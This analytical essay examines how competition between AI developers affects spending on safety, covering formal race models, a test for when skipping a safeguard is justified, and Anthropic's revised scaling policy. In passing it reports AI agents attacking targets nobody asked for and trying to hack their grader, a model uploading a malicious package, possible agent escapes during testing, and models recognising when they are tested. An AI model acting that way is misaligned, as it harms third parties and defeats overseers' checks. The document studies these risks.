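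The expert puts the drone company in the first row, where both figures round to 0.0%, and recommends giving up on what nobody can save. If the chance were 15%, looking for improvements would make sense. Upgrading from 99.9% to 99.95% roughly doubles the odds but adds only 0.05 percentage points, because the curve is flat at that end too.

A reduction in risk that rounds to zero can still be valuable if the stakes are high enough. If eight billion lives were at stake, reducing the risk by 0.0004 percentage points would save 32,000 lives in expectation. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to move effort to a more promising project, but a weak reason to do nothing if no such project exists.

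Karnofsky doesn't think people are at the bottom of the curve. In *Success without dignity*, he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety barely grows and makes no surprising discoveries. He argues that making roughly human-level AI safe might be easy, and that safe systems could then help control dangerous ones. He compares imperfect safety measures to a bednet with holes, since someone sleeping under one may still avoid malaria.

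Karnofsky admits that parts of his case are vague and that it relies on luck. He considers three main objections, including that AI could become very powerful before people have learned to control weaker systems, and gives each less than a 50% chance of being right. The objections could together still be a serious problem. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 12.5%. That is far from the bottom of the curve, and even a correct objection wouldn't make disaster certain.

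On Karnofsky's view, a 50% check is well worth having, even if it covers only part of the danger. If the total risk of extinction is 50% and the check lowers it to 40%, it saves 800 million lives in expectation. The company should then look for another check that catches different failures.

On Yudkowsky's view, the company should doubt that the check will work. A check that could prevent half of all disasters would raise a doomed project's chance of success from almost zero to about 50%. The project would stay near the bottom of the curve only if whatever defeats its other safeguards nearly always defeats the check too. The expert in MIRI's dialogue warns that nobody can add security to a system as an afterthought. A company in that position would do better to start again with a safer design, led by someone who understands the danger, even if the check catches half of the attacks in its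 tests.

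## How competition between developers affects spending on safety

If a company spends 25 weeks upgrading a filter before releasing an AI model, a rival that skips the upgrade may get to market first. Researchers have built several models of how much developers compromise on safety as a result.

### A race between two teams

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down:

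score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

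µ determines how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an average payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its average payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety.

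The two teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where each has an average payoff of 0.25. If one team went down to 0.4, it would again win 59.5% of the time, but its payoff would fall to 0.24. Both teams choosing 0.5 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at total safety.

For *n* teams, the equilibrium is:

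*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount δ. Its chance of winning rises by δ ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of δ. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

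The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about one another. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these results:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ of 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

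Lower enmity and a greater weight on skill always reduce the risk or leave it unchanged. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are rarely all weak.

Information about capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can win only by reducing its safety. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The second team does at least as well by losing if (1 − *e*) × *s* is at least *s* − Δ, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader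 can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ ÷ *e* without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. Halving the enmity doubles this to 0.4.

These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or *e* for AI companies. They also depend on the strong assumptions that the developer with the highest score always wins, that only the winner's safety matters, and that each added unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount.

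### When the outcome depends partly on luck

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the weaker side win sometimes, and add a number *m* that measures how decisive a lead is. If two states know that they are equally capable and have an enmity of 1, the equilibrium safety level is 2 ÷ *m*, up to a maximum of 1. Both states choose total safety if a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55% chance of winning (*m* = 2). They choose 0.5 if it gives a 60% chance (*m* = 4), and 0.2 if it gives a 73% chance (*m* = 10).

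Luck also changes how information affects risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when enmity is fairly high, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck matters little. In less decisive races, public knowledge can reduce risk because a weak state can see that it has little to gain from cutting corners on safety.

One of their historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build missiles. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The case fits the model, but a few selected examples can't test it.

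The second assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster, makes the original model too optimistic. A company that is losing can still release a dangerous system or let an agent escape during a test. In the extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. If both count equally, equilibrium safety with two teams falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each team gets only half the benefit of its own precautions when it wins, so it takes fewer.

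### Falling behind

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, but states in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) can wait until they understand a technology better. The 2022 model shows when a state that has fallen behind will gamble, and why a safer technology can lead to more disasters.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows both effects. A state that is behind will lose if it waits. If it deploys its technology now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 40% chance of losing anyway. Winning is worth 1, disaster is worth 0 and, with an enmity of 0.25, losing is worth 0.75. Deploying is therefore worth 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7, so the state waits. If researchers halve the chance of disaster to 10%, the chance of losing after deployment rises to 50%. Deploying is then worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.775,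 so the state deploys, and the risk of disaster from its decision rises from zero to 10%.

With an enmity of 0.5, the state would have taken a 20% risk anyway, so the researchers' work would have halved the risk as intended. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when it makes a technology just safe enough to use.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence that falling behind encourages risk-taking. Participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. Participants had much less at stake than a company does, but the experiment at least shows that attitudes to risk alone didn't determine how careful they were.

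### When there is no single winner

AI companies can earn money without being first, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously rather than race to a finish line. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause development at any time. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of it, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

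If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader stops and waits for safety to catch up, purely out of self-interest. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible, so the firms can end up racing even though both would earn more at the safer pace.

Openness about capabilities makes restraint easier to sustain. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite conclusion about information, largely because the teams in its model choose only once and can't react to one another.

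In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competition in which the leading lab still wins a prize, but the other labs earn something too. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable.

| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
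|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |

The figures for three labs are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the scenario's speed. The other rows show how the result changes from that baseline, so they are only as reliable as the scenario. The gap is large because a racing lab needs a much bigger reduction in risk to justify waiting. In the model, another month's delay would be justified under a common rule if it cut the cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would require a cut of 8.3 points, mostly because it could lose the prize during that month.

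Labs in this model also respond to any safety improvement by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

### Can one careful company slow the others?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. With enough firms, each keeps racing even when it expects the outcome to be bad for itself, because quitting would give up its chance of winning without protecting it from a catastrophe caused by the others.

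The three researchers are more hopeful about a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly. Their model implies that competitors should respond by slowing down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work.

Gan finds that when labs are roughly level and one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is more than *n* × (*n* − 2) times what a lab would be worth without it, where *n* is the number of labs. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it has to be more than three times a lab's value without it, and with four, more than eight times. One lab's restraint is therefore more promising in a race between two labs than in a race among many, but even with two, Gan expects it to achieve much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

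### When safety doesn't slow a developer down

A self-driving car that keeps crashing won't sell, however fast it goes. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use this example to show that the safety cost can be small or even negative. In their model, a developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance:

odds of avoiding disaster = *A* × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

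*A* measures how productive safety work is, and α measures how quickly safety improves with more computing. Better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe if θ is large, but doesn't conflict with safety if θ is zero or negative.

The value of θ determines whether cheaper computing reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing used for them, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles the computing it uses for each. If θ is 0.5, that chance rises to about 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, it falls to about 88.3%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

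A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, since that developer can win easily and spend the rest on safety. But a small subsidy may make disaster more likely, even if it goes to the somewhat more careful developer, because its rival may spend less on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving many numerical cases, so there may be exceptions.

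### Which safeguards go first

A developer's first safeguards often slow it down much less than its last ones, but *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that equal increases in safety always reduce speed by the same amount. Suppose instead that, in the two-team example, total safety still reduces a team's speed by one unit, but a safety level of *s* reduces it by only *s*¹⁰. Reaching 0.5 then reduces speed by about 0.001, and reaching 0.9 reduces it by 0.35. The equilibrium safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.74, so the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 26%. Competition still leads the teams to give up only 5% of the speed that total safety would require, but it now reduces safety by only about a quarter.

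The same thing happens with a list of safeguards. In this invented example, the risk is 32% with no safeguards, and each one halves the remaining risk.

| Safeguard | Delay in weeks | Risk removed, in percentage points | Points per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Account monitoring | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Internal red team | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Outside red team | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Filter upgrade | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |

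A developer with no close rival might use all five safeguards and accept a delay of 31 weeks. If a rival appears and each week of delay matters as much to the developer as half a percentage point of risk, the developer will drop the outside red team and the filter upgrade. This saves 24 weeks, and the other three safeguards still remove 28 of the 31 points.

But the remaining risk has quadrupled, from 1% to 4%. If the hazard is human extinction, the extra three percentage points amount to 240 million expected deaths. A competing developer may therefore give up safeguards that, for the world as a whole, are well worth the money.

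A very close race can lead developers to drop even the safeguards that barely slow them down. If the smallest lead decides the outcome and two teams know they are level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other. Safety then falls to zero unless some safety measures don't slow development at all.

Even when competition is less intense, developers may not start by dropping the safeguards that prevent the least harm per week of work. One reason is that a company bears only part of the harm. Suppose two safeguards each take four weeks. The first prevents 100 units of harm, one of which would fall on the company, and the second prevents ten units, five of which would. Under pressure, the company will drop the first, even though it prevents ten times as much harm.

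Racing also makes time more valuable relative to money. A company may keep a filter that costs millions of dollars to run but cancel a month of testing that costs much less, because only the testing delays the release. That makes sense for winning the race, but it may not remove the most risk per dollar.

The company may also misjudge how much protection each safeguard adds. Cheap training techniques tend to fail under the same conditions, so a company that keeps three of them and drops an expensive safeguard of a different kind may lose far more protection than it expects. Safeguards against rare disasters are especially easy to undervalue because they can go years without visibly catching anything. Shlegeris also pointed out that companies under outside pressure may keep whichever safeguards satisfy their critics.

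### When competition rewards safety

Will Rinehart argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has made AI safer, because pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to elicit deception, flattery or sabotage. A second model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called this the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that engineers can keep trying to improve.

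Scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made progress. This is good evidence that companies can improve safety while racing, but weaker evidence that racing caused the improvement, because nobody can compare these companies with similar ones that had no rivals. Rinehart also notes that xAI was an exception, although it faced much the same competition. Some of the fall could also come from models getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

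A more direct way for competition to improve safety is through customers who prefer safer products. In the two-team model, suppose that customers' money lets a careful team recover a share *b* of the speed it gives up for safety. The equilibrium becomes:

*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n* × (1 − *b*)), up to a maximum of 1

When *e* = 1 and µ = 1, customers need to make up only half of the lost speed for two teams to both choose total safety, but 80% of it for five teams to do so.

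Customers can reward only the safety they notice, though, and they have little reason to pay for protecting strangers.

| Hazard | Does the customer notice? | Who is harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes records | Almost always | Mostly the customer |
| A chatbot invents facts | Often | Mostly the customer |
| A model writes insecure code | Often only after an attack | The customer and its users |
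| A model helps make a pathogen | The customer asked for it | Mostly other people |
| A model misbehaves inside the developer | Rarely | Possibly everyone |

Competition should therefore work best at preventing deleted records and invented facts. It may do harm in the pathogen case, since honest customers notice when a filter wrongly refuses them but not when it stops somebody else's attack. A company that wants to please them has a reason to loosen the filter.

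Even for visible faults, customers notice large improvements much more easily than small ones. Suppose a business gives an agent 1,000 tasks. If 10% go wrong, a check that catches half of the faults reduces them from about 100 to 50, which the business will notice. Raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.95% reduces the average number of faults from 1 to 0.5, a difference the business can't detect. Customers are therefore more likely to reward the cheap check than the expensive upgrade, unless they are large enough to measure the effects of both.

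The kind of customer matters as well. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects businesses and governments to be more risk-averse than consumers, who often know less about what they are buying and don't bear all of the harm. It also warns that misuse and misalignment are harder for governments to manage when AI companies use their models internally. A company that makes its money from internal use also has no outside customers to complain.

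A developer's staff might give it a reason to spend money on safety. They can see safeguards that customers can't, and a company that loses good researchers because it is careless will also develop AI more slowly. But staff who own shares benefit if their company beats its competitors, and those who joined to build powerful AI quickly may prefer an employer that takes more risks.

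## Whether competitive pressure justifies cutting corners

A company in a close race may decide to skip a safeguard because it thinks the world would be worse off if it lost. Its reasoning has four premises:

1. Rivals will not wait while the company finishes its safety work.
2. Those rivals are less careful than the company is.
3. A careful company that stays in front can reduce the total risk from AI.
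4. The skipped safeguard adds less risk than the lost lead would.

None of these premises is about profit, so a company that cared only about preventing a catastrophe could accept all four. If they were true, it would be right to skip the safeguard. But a company that cares mainly about money can use the same argument as an excuse.

### A simplified test

Let *q* be the amount by which skipping the safeguard raises the company's chance of leading. Let *g* be the extra risk of catastrophe if a rival leads instead, and *d* the risk that skipping adds. Skipping lowers the total risk only if:

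*q* × *g* > *d*

Suppose skipping a safeguard would raise a company's chance of leading by five percentage points, and a catastrophe is ten percentage points more likely if a rival leads. The company can then accept at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points of added risk from skipping it.

Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards. Letting a safeguard's reliability fall from 99.95% to 99.9% adds 0.005 percentage points of risk, a hundredth of the limit. Dropping a check that is 50% reliable, when it is the only safeguard, adds five percentage points, ten times the limit. On these numbers, the company may skip the expensive upgrade but has to keep the cheap check.

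The test counts the added risk in full whether or not the company takes the lead. That is reasonable if its AI agents could escape during testing, since a losing company can cause that disaster too. If the danger came only from the winner's system, and the company had a 50% chance of winning after skipping the safeguard, the limit would double to one point, but the check would still fail.

The company also has to test the combined effect of everything it plans to skip. Suppose two independent safeguards each stop 99% of cases of the same 10% hazard. Removing either one adds only about 0.1 percentage points of risk, because the other still works. Two teams could therefore each pass the test and remove a different safeguard, which together would add about ten points.

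Rivals can make the same calculation. If two evenly matched companies each skip a step that adds 0.3 points of risk, neither gains ground on the other, so the true value of *q* is zero. Total risk, however, rises by about 0.6 points. The same thing happens in the formal race models, where both teams end up worse off than if they had stayed careful.

### How much of a lead does a safeguard cost?

The value of *q* depends on how long the safeguard takes and how close the rivals are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

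Suppose a company is three months ahead of its only close rival, and chance events will shift this gap by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. The company then has a 69% chance of still being ahead when it matters. The table shows how much of that chance the company gives up by waiting, and the most added risk at which not waiting would still be justified if *g* is ten points.

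| Delay | Chance of leading lost, in percentage points | Most added risk that passes the test, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 6 weeks | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| 25 weeks | 37 | 3.7 |

Skipping a check that takes a week to build is therefore even harder to justify than the first example suggested, because it adds five points of risk and the limit is only 0.14. Skipping a 25-week upgrade adds 0.005 points, which is easy to justify, but only if the upgrade would delay the release. If engineers can finish it while other work continues, the company loses none of its lead, and the argument gives no reason to skip it.

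Companies also have options between finishing every test and releasing to everyone, such as giving a new model to a few vetted customers while testing continues. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers in the summer after American officials judged its capabilities worrying. The same officials had earlier caused Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. When a government can hold back every leading company, one that rushes its tests may gain nothing, because it will have to wait anyway.

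### Will rivals wait?

Karnofsky doesn't think of the AI race as a coordination problem. In a classic coordination problem, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced, so they have a reason to seek an agreement. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that some companies not far behind today's leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A company that would rather race than have everyone slow down has no reason to sign an agreement.

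Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute is more hopeful. He told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026 that a few people could agree to slow down. Both men could be right, since the few people who run the leading companies might agree while a competitor trailing them refused.

Since Karnofsky wrote in February, the leading companies have become much more willing to talk about slowing down. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed it. According to Fortune, the signers said the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

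In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators at each company with the same access as an employee, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. But endorsing a slowdown that hasn't happened yet takes little sacrifice, so their responses are weaker evidence than a delayed release would be.

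An agreement among American companies alone could also provide only limited extra time. If they are eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer, they can all wait six months and keep a two-month lead, but they lose the lead if they wait a year. Within that limit, a company that waits alongside its American rivals does not fall behind them, and *q* is close to zero for most safeguards.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer that finds dangerous capabilities in a model pauses some of its work and notifies other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have studied the capabilities and put precautions in place. The simplest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

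So the first premise is true of some rivals and probably false of others. A company that relies on it should be able to name the rival that won't wait and estimate how far behind that rival is.

### Are the rivals less careful?

Two companies can't each be more careful than the other. If a catastrophe is ten percentage points more likely under company B than under company A, then *g* is +10 for A and −10 for B. B therefore has no case for cutting corners to stay ahead of A, and should prefer that A win. If both companies believe they are the more careful one, at least one is wrong, and an outsider with no other information should expect *g* to average zero.

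The value of *g* also depends on which rival would take the lead. If a company delays, the rival most likely to benefit is one much like itself, though the company may justify its haste by pointing to the most reckless developer in the industry. Suppose 80% of the lost chance of leading goes to a rival that is two points riskier, and 20% to one that is 30 points riskier. The right value of *g* is then the weighted average, 7.6 points, rather than 30.

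Recent events suggest that the safety gap between the leaders may be small. In the attack on Hugging Face in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them. Amodei calls this a warning to every developer and says that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python packages. Either company would have trouble proving that the other is ten points worse, though the incidents don't show that the two are equally careful.

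Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests a larger gap, with an 80% chance of things going well if your company builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet. If the company has a 30% chance of leading, giving up that chance adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points of risk.

That is a good argument against quitting the race, but a much weaker one against slowing down. With the same numbers, a delay that lowers the company's chance of leading by five points, to 25%, adds only one point to the overall risk. The company's own risk matters only if it leads, so the delay is worthwhile if the company uses the time to cut that risk from 20% to below 16%.

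### Does staying in front make the world safer?

Anthropic has built its strategy around the third premise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a successful company can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in that practice.

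Karnofsky has another reason to want a careful company in front. He argues that the company leading a race can most credibly propose that everyone slow down, since nobody can accuse it of proposing this only because it is losing.

But Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up everyone else, and that a company can influence others without being first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds to both points. If Anthropic's racing leads others to race, and its safety practices are still "woefully inadequate", then spreading those practices along with the racing is a bad tradeoff. The objection is much weaker if moderate care is enough to make AI safe.

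The admissions change the numbers in the test. Suppose a company would be ten points safer than its rivals as the leader, but could achieve six of those points through its influence from second place. Leading then adds only four points, and the limit in the first example falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the company's haste also makes its rivals hurry, adding 0.2 points to the risk from them, the limit falls to zero.

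Staying ahead of rivals lowers the risk only if the company would eventually use its lead to slow down, do safety work that its rivals wouldn't do, or bring them to an agreement. A company that skips safeguards to get ahead, and then skips more to stay ahead, never uses the time it has gained.

### Estimates that favour the company

Nobody has measured *q* or *g*, and the people who estimate them usually want to release the product. They may overestimate how much harm a delay would do, think too badly of their rivals and be too confident in the safeguards that remain. These errors multiply. If a company believes that *q* is 5% and *g* is ten points, it will accept up to 0.5 points of added risk. If the true figures are 1% and two points, the limit should be 0.02 points, 25 times lower. The company would then accept a step that adds 0.1 points of risk, even though that is five times the correct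 limit.

The upgrade from 99.9% to 99.95% is still safe to skip in this example, because it adds only 0.005 points. A company could guard against its own bias by skipping only upgrades that are safe to skip by a wide margin.

Karnofsky has described feeling this pressure at Anthropic. Under its old safety framework, declaring that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he was glad to remove the pressure by changing the framework.

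Removing the automatic pause makes it easier for a company to be honest about a model's capabilities, but the company still has a stake in what it concludes about them. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that a race to the bottom is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

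Outside evaluators can help with *d* because they can examine the safeguard and the model. They are less helpful with *q* and *g*, which depend on what competing companies are doing in secret. An evaluator working inside more than one company could compare them, which may be the best reason for companies to accept Amodei's first step.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a developer changing its commitments because of what rivals might do. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The promise remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version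 2.2* (2025), which describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped it. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

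Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the tests for dangerous capabilities were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted toward competitiveness. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a research institute, reports that the highest level of security for model weights isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

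The company could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. It decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, directly states the first three premises of the competitive argument. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least protected developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

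### What the new policy requires

An appendix to the policy has a table setting out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
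| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first commitment makes Anthropic use its lead to delay, as the third premise requires. But neither commitment to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some of them are less careful. The second commitment lapses if even one competitor has weak safeguards.

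Karnofsky admits these commitments are weak. He calls them a way to signal intentions and says both their upsides and downsides are pretty low. Anthropic can't see its competitors' safeguards well, and a stricter promise might force a costly pause that nobody thought was useful. More reliable information about those safeguards would remove much of this objection.

The policy also covers cases where Anthropic goes ahead even though AI is posing a high risk across the industry. If it justifies this by arguing that its own models add little to the risk that others already create, it has to publish what it knows about its competitors, how that affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, whereas normally the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy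 can decide.

These rules are useful because an argument about added risk can mislead even when its numbers are right. Suppose five companies' models would all give an attacker the same instructions for a weapon. If any one company fixed its model, the attacker would use another, so each can truthfully report that its model adds no risk, even though together they create all of it. The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, but it doesn't say how high they would have to be before the company stopped.

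### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Karnofsky pushed for the change for about a year, and thinks the promise to pause was never a good idea. He expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone that they are dangerous. A company that paused during this period would look alarmist and encourage its rivals, and would probably help them raise money and recruit staff. He can imagine circumstances in which a company would be right to pause alone, but doesn't trust anybody to define them in advance.

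Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's 2023 proposal for policies of this kind included an escape clause that let a company continue if rivals' progress created unacceptable risks and the company had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers that language too dramatic, since he doubts there will be a clear moment when a company knows its work has become unsafe.

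In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals that are meant to be difficult but achievable. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he aimed for a personal record rather than a world record. Anthropic finished automating its jailbreak tests nearly three months before the target date, which is some early evidence for his view, though it could also mean that the target was too easy.

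The longest reply to Karnofsky's post came from a reader who had often asked Anthropic's staff about the policy. The reader says employees described it more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and said people should hold the company to its thresholds. The reader therefore sees the change as a broken promise, even though the text always allowed revisions. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the wrong impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

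The same reader had told employees for years that the security they were promising was out of reach, and they had dismissed the warning. This supports Karnofsky's claim that the old commitments were unrealistic. But it also means the company had made a promise it could probably keep only by stopping, while some of its staff used that promise to reassure critics.

The test leaves out lost credibility. A company that could convincingly promise to go slowly might lead its rivals to slow down too, but each promise it withdraws makes the next one less convincing. Karnofsky replies that such a policy would not have made any frontier company pause for long, which would mean that Anthropic lost a reputation for something it was never going to do. He also argues that admitting this early is better than abandoning the policy at the last moment.

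### The first test of the new approach

One of the policy's thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automating research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably hadn't met it. Both can be true, since the safety document was about a single model and Anthropic was telling investors about the company's direction.

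Karnofsky says that crossing the top research threshold under the old policy would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown, possibly for years. The old and new thresholds are defined differently, so we can't be sure the old policy would have applied. But this is close to the case he was worried about, and it came only nine months after the policy changed.

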